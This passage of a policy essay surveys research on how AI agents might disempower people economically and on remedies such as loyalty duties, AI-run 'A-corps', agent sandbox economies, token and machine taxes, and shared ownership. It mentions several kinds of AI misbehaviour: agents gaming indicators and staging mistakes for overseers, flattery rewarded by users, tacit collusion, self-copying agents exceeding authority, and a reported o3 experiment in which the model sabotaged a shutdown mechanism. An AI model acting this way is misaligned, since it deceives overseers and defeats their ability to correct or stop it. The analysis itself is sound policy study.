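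A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. A user who occasionally asks for advice on a minor decision would get a mild rating for distorted action, while one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life would get a severe one. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

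Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm, such as users who sent messages that the AI had written and later regretted it. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

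In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, because new models came out around then but the kind of people who sent feedback may also have changed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may have enjoyed flattery, or some may want to hand over decisions. Either way, a company that used approval ratings to check whether its agents served people well could reward conversations that risk disempowering users.

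The study's definition covers only part of what an economic index would need. Sharma and colleagues point out that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation, by understanding it correctly and acting on their own values. Everyone in economy C could pass the same test despite having no influence over how the economy works. The method could still be useful for economic decisions if researchers applied it to agents that manage money and compared what users said they wanted with what the agents bought.

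### When agents pursue the indicator

An indicator becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to raise it. Duvenaud expects fights over the measures people care about most. If a law guaranteed humans 10% of GDP, for example, hybrids of humans and AI might campaign to count as human. The official figure could then stay above 10% while the people the law was meant to protect got almost nothing. Or people might come to regard the hybrids as worthy successors who deserved a share, and no one could tell from the statistics which description was right.

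Agents and companies could game other measures with simpler tricks. An agent rewarded for raising human consumption could sign its user up for subscriptions she never uses. A company that had to keep 99% of its AI's decisions reversible could let customers return 999 small purchases and make one irreversible merger. A firm that wanted to show its staff really oversaw their agents could have the agents make obvious mistakes for the staff to correct.

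Selecting agents by their scores can make the scores less reliable, even if no agent cheats deliberately. Suppose a regulator scores thousands of agents on how well they serve people, and each score is the sum of the agent's true quality and an unrelated error. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an agent that scores ten points above average is only five points better on average. If companies find ways to raise scores without improving service, so that the error's variance triples, an agent with the same score is only 2.5 points better on average. Companies that copied the highest scorers would increasingly copy agents that were good at the test.

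*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems pursue a measure of human power, based on how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals, and take account of how that power is shared. Such a system wouldn't need to know which goal a person has, and would have a reason to keep people's options open and tell them what it expects others to do. But the proposal doesn't examine people's ability to influence what other people can achieve, which is a large part of economic power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns against using such measures as targets. For example, an AI that gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons would have given them enormous theoretical power that they could barely use.

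A regulator can also make indicators harder to manipulate. It could select purchases at random, have customers make those choices again themselves, and tell the agents which purchases were selected only afterwards. An agent could then prepare for the test only by choosing well every time or by influencing the customers. The regulator could also keep some measures out of companies' targets and check whether they moved with the published ones. For instance, if reported consumption rose while customers' own choices diverged further from their agents', the regulator would have reason to look for unwanted subscriptions. The people who ran these checks would need to be independent of the companies that made the agents. They would also need to do some of the work without AI, because an auditing agent built on the same model as the agents it audits could easily share their mistakes.

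## Rules that could keep the economy tied to people

A regulator who finds that agents have been signing people up for unwanted subscriptions needs a rule to enforce. Most of the rules researchers have proposed would each protect only one of people's ties to the economy.

### Duties on agents and the companies behind them

An estate agent working for a seller can't secretly take money from the buyer. A duty of loyalty would hold AI agents to a similar rule, so the company behind Leila's shopping agent couldn't steer her towards shops that paid it. Under a weaker duty of disclosure, the company could take the money as long as it told her. Both duties aim to keep purchases in line with what buyers want. Disclosure is easier to enforce, because an inspector can read a contract between an AI company and a shop but can't tell why an agent recommended that shop. But disclosure achieves less, because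 contented customers have little reason to read a notice about commissions. In the e-book experiment, people whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored books seemed about as content as anyone else.

An agent's loyalty to its user is hard to define when the user's instructions don't cover a situation. According to Hadfield and Koh, how an agent fills such gaps and when it stops to ask are design choices. A law could require agents to ask before spending more than £200, for example, or before buying anything the user can't return.

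Loyalty wouldn't lower prices, though, because a pricing agent that avoids a price war is being loyal to the firm that runs it. Edelman and colleagues make the general point that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Competition law is meant to keep sellers' agents competing, but it struggles with tacit collusion.

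A duty also needs someone who can be held responsible for it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and send out cheaper ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that authorised the connection. Registration would link each agent's actions to a person or company, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Licensing would go further, for example by barring an agent from managing pensions until it had passed a test.

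Some relevant law already exists. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. A 2025 California law stops developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data even if it wasn't careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a bad purchase. Arbel and colleagues note that company directors must be human in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. A general register of AI agents is still a proposal in both America and Europe.

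The biggest weakness of all these duties is that anyone can download a capable model and run it without telling a regulator. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register voluntarily. Requiring banks and shops to refuse unregistered agents would probably work better than trying to find those agents, since an agent that can't pay for anything can't do much in a market.

### Companies that AI runs

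Arbel and colleagues think holding people responsible won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. They want the law to penalise the agents directly, for practical reasons that don't depend on whether AI is conscious. To make this possible, they propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name.

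The owner of an A-corp would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other agents. Without the certificate, no contract or payment would count as the company's. Every valid action would be traceable to a human owner, and a court could take the company's property if its agents broke the law. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to avoid fines and to share power only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose managers failed to do this would run out of money. Each surviving company would behave like a single agent with stable aims, and the law could deter it.

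Suppose an A-corp could make £200,000 from a fraud, with an even chance of a £600,000 fine. If it has £1 million, the expected fine is £300,000, which is more than it would gain. If it has only £100,000, a court can take at most £300,000, including the proceeds of the fraud. The expected loss is then £150,000, so the fraud is profitable. Requiring insurance could partly fix this, but in general the threat of a fine works only on an AI that has a lot to lose.

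The main objection is that A-corps could speed up people's loss of control. The good behaviour of A-corps depends on AI managers controlling substantial wealth and wanting to keep it. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top managers, which are AI systems, and competition would favour companies that guard their resources well. An A-corp that never paid a dividend would closely resemble the firms described earlier that reinvest everything, except that it would have no human manager to object.

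Human ownership is an effective safeguard if the owners can dismiss the manager and withdraw money. The law could guarantee both, for instance by letting owners cancel the certificate at any time and requiring a minimum payout. But a manager that expected to lose its position soon would have less reason to protect the company's money, so fines would deter it less. It is also unclear whether fines would deter current models at all. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, and a penalty can't influence an agent without them. A-corps seem most useful for limited businesses with active owners, and most dangerous as a way to hold wealth indefinitely.

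### A separate economy for agents

A government could regulate the markets where AI agents trade, rather than each agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. Someone may design a sandbox economy deliberately, or it may emerge as people adopt agents. Sandbox economies also vary in permeability, which is how much they and the human economy can affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards one that is unplanned and highly permeable. At the extreme of permeability, agents simply take part in the ordinary economy, so a crash among them would affect everyone.

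A designed sandbox could have its own currency of credits, with limits on exchanging them for pounds or dollars. If agents' trading then went wrong, the first losses would be in credits. The sandbox couldn't be completely sealed, because an agent booking a holiday eventually has to deal with a real hotel. Agents could also use credits to settle small conflicts. If two agents are trying to book the same holiday flat, one can give way in return for credits and spend them on something its user cares about more.

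Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose three neighbours share 30 hours of computing time and 30 hours of a household robot each week, and each neighbour's agent gets 100 credits. Leila's agent spends 90 credits on computing, Tom's spends 60 and Maria's spends 30, and each agent spends the rest on the robot. Together they spend 180 credits on computing and 120 on the robot, so the prices settle at 6 and 4 credits an hour.

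| Hours of computing and robot | Leila | Tom | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets, faithful agents | 15 and 2.5 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 17.5 |
| Maria's agent misjudges her wants | 11.25 and 5 | 7.5 and 20 | 11.25 and 5 |
| Leila buys 300 extra credits | 24 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 2 and 14 |

The result in the first row passes Dworkin's envy test, because nobody would prefer another person's hours to their own. All three bundles cost 100 credits, so each agent could have bought either of the others but chose its own.

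In the second row, Maria's agent wrongly spends 90% of its credits on computing, so she would much rather have Tom's hours. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee a fair result if some agents are worse than others. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a version of the test in which the agents do the comparing. The second row passes that version because Maria's agent rates its purchases as satisfactory, so a regulator would have to ask Maria herself to discover the problem.

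The auction would reduce the influence of wealth over the resources inside it, but it wouldn't change who owns wealth outside it. People without agents would need another way to take part. The hardest problem is keeping the boundary closed. If credits buy something valuable, people will offer money for them, and if Leila builds up 400 credits this way, Tom's computing time falls from 10 hours to 4. Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a property that no single actor controls. Each company gains by connecting its agents to the outside, even if all the companies would be safer with a boundary.

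### Taxing AI

Neither an auction nor a duty of loyalty helps someone who has no money to spend. Governments could give people an income, but they currently raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, raising capital's share from 40% to 90% lowers the maximum from 46% of GDP to less than 10%.

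In the first of two stages that Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose, while people are still the main consumers, governments could rely on taxing what people buy. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax for this stage. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the reported numbers. If a check from outside failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the model's inner workings only as a last resort.

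The tax would fund public benefits, which would help people pay for their purchases. Irwin and colleagues would collect it where people use the tokens, so countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too. They acknowledge that the tax could discourage innovation and that models running on users' own machines are an unsolved problem.

A more serious objection is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, exempting businesses' use of AI as an input to avoid discouraging investment. Leila would pay the tax on her shopping agent, while the shop would pay none on the agent that sets its prices. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI would also owe nothing, although they present the tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop favouring machines over workers. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue efficiently, but it leaves trade between machines untaxed.

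Korinek and Lockwood's second stage deals with that trade. If AI systems both produce most things and use up a growing share of them, taxing human consumption may raise too little, so governments would tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose machines worth £1,000 billion would otherwise grow in value by 10% a year. A 4% tax on their value raises £40 billion in the first year and leaves growth of 6%. An 8% tax raises £80 billion but leaves growth of only 2%, so after about 18 years the lower tax brings in more each year. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later. In a simple version of the model, it equals the rate at which people discount future income, which economists often put at around 4% a year.

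This is the only tax here that would directly redirect output from an economy of machines to people. It would fail if the AI systems, or the people behind them, became powerful enough to refuse to pay.

### Giving people capital instead of income

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing money by how much control over capital they give people. It sets aside how governments would raise the money. Private charity ranks last because it gives recipients no control. The table covers the other four ways.

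| Form | What people control | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Their votes in elections | The state stops paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares | Shares, through the government | A few politicians control the fund |
| Universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares | Dividends and any voting rights | People sell, or get shares without votes |
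| Basic capital with "kill switches" | The power to stop some machines | Accidents, blackmail and sabotage |

The argument for giving people a kill switch over machines is that a government that no longer needs workers may eventually stop paying a basic income. Being able to shut down the machines would restore something like the power workers had when they could strike.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour is not considered very valuable. A citizen who cheats on taxes also faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, so the tax system partly enforces itself. But nobody knows whether this support would last in a society without workers.

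A government could also pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want to. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. People may save too little, especially if they are used to relying on wages. Concentrated capital can threaten everybody, so one person's shares also help protect other people. And a large fund can invest in private companies and coordinate its votes more cheaply than millions of small savers can.

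Shared ownership aims to give people back both income and some influence over investment. But owners will have little influence if their shares carry no votes or they can't judge what managers tell them. A sovereign fund could hire experts to judge for them, but the public would then have to control the fund. Kill switches require no expertise to use, but they are dangerous because a machine shut down in protest may be supplying a hospital. They would also have to work even if the machine resisted. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off.

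Even a generous dividend may leave people with little to do. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could be materially secure and still need permission from a few firms or state institutions to start a project or solve a local problem. Access to computing power and tools might reduce this dependence more than extra income would.

### Policies for an uncertain future

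Nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, so a policy that suits one future may be wasteful in another. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas compare eleven policies on four criteria: durability across scenarios, agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, and feasibility. A Google DeepMind research paper of the same title extends the comparison to 24 interventions. There, Jacobs and Imas favour a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

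A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. Suppose it guarantees £12,000 a year and withdraws 40p for each pound earned. Someone who earns £10,000 gets £8,000, and someone who earns £30,000 gets nothing. The scheme costs little if AI replaces few workers, and payments rise automatically if it replaces many, so nobody has to predict the losses. This makes it attractive on durability and welfare. Tax offices could probably run it, too. But it gives people no say over capital, and it costs the most when taxes on wages raise the least.

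The DeepMind paper based its verdict on an automated evaluation by several AI agents. The forecasting studies showed that such agents can share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent economists. The paper's general approach has wider support. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers four scenarios and also favours policies that work across them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10%. It would turn to new taxes, basic income and shared ownership only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and the company is less certain about the right answers there.

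It makes sense for a government to wait before increasing spending, since it can do so quickly. Waiting to secure ownership and voting rights is riskier, because people may later have too little bargaining power to win them.

### Paying for how people's lives go

Under all of these policies, firms still produce because somebody pays them for what they sell. Edelman and colleagues propose instead to reward firms for how their users' lives go, judged with thick models of value, and to tax activity that has become detached from people. This would tie production directly to human benefit instead of using purchases as a sign of it.

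Suppose a city wants to pay a company if its app reduces loneliness. The city offers the app to a random half of 2,000 volunteers. Six months later, 58% of those with the app and 52% of the others say they have a friend they could call in an emergency. The app has apparently helped 6% of its 1,000 users, or 60 people. The city pays £500 for each of them, so the company earns £30,000. The company would earn nothing if the app just kept people scrolling alone, however much they used it.

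Even this careful test is imprecise. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so the right payment could be between £8,000 and £52,000. Bigger trials are more precise, but only large firms could afford them. The benefits of a school or a pension also take decades to appear.

The strongest objection is that somebody has to judge what counts as a better life. The firm can't be the judge because it wants the money. Users know most about their own lives, but conversations with Claude that risked disempowering them got a thumbs-up more often than usual. A government agency could impose one official definition on everyone. The least bad answer may be to let users choose, before they start using a service, among several evaluators that take no money from it. A religious family and a secular one could then apply different standards.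 This would work better for services that people use knowingly than for a mine or a power station.

The tax faces a similar difficulty. A chip factory may supply both a cancer hospital and an automated mine that serves nobody, and tracing every chip to a person would be hopeless. A cruder version could tax profits that companies keep and refund the tax when they pay the money out to people. That would put pressure on a company that never intended to pay anyone, but it would also penalise a young firm saving to build care homes.

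### Can one country act alone?

Anthropic argues that rules to slow job losses must apply to all AI companies, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to those that don't. Countries face the same pressure when they regulate production, but less of it when they regulate sales to their own residents.

A country can adopt a duty of loyalty on its own, because any AI company that wants customers there has to comply, wherever the company is based. The same is true of a token tax. However, Irwin and colleagues consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes, and a country that depends on foreign models may have little choice but to give in if their makers threaten to withdraw. South Korea's prime minister has proposed linking a basic income to taxes on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*.

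Taxing machines where they operate is much harder for one country to do alone. If a 4% tax cuts the growth of a country's machines from 10% to 6% a year, after 20 years the country will have less than half as many machines as an equally rich rival without the tax. Its people will have benefited from the revenue, but the country may be weaker in trade and war, and owners would have moved some of the machines abroad long before then. Shared ownership is less vulnerable to companies moving because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a fund or a citizen that owns shares still receives dividends after the move. Even a small country that can't regulate the foreign AI industry could buy part of it, though it would then depend on foreign courts to protect its claim.

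Sandboxes and A-corps depend most on what other countries do. Agents can get around one country's sandbox by trading through another country. If even one country let AI-run companies hold assets without human owners, such companies could register there, as shipowners register vessels under foreign flags to avoid stricter rules. Other governments could refuse to enforce those companies' contracts or to let them own local property, but their own firms would be asking to trade with those companies.
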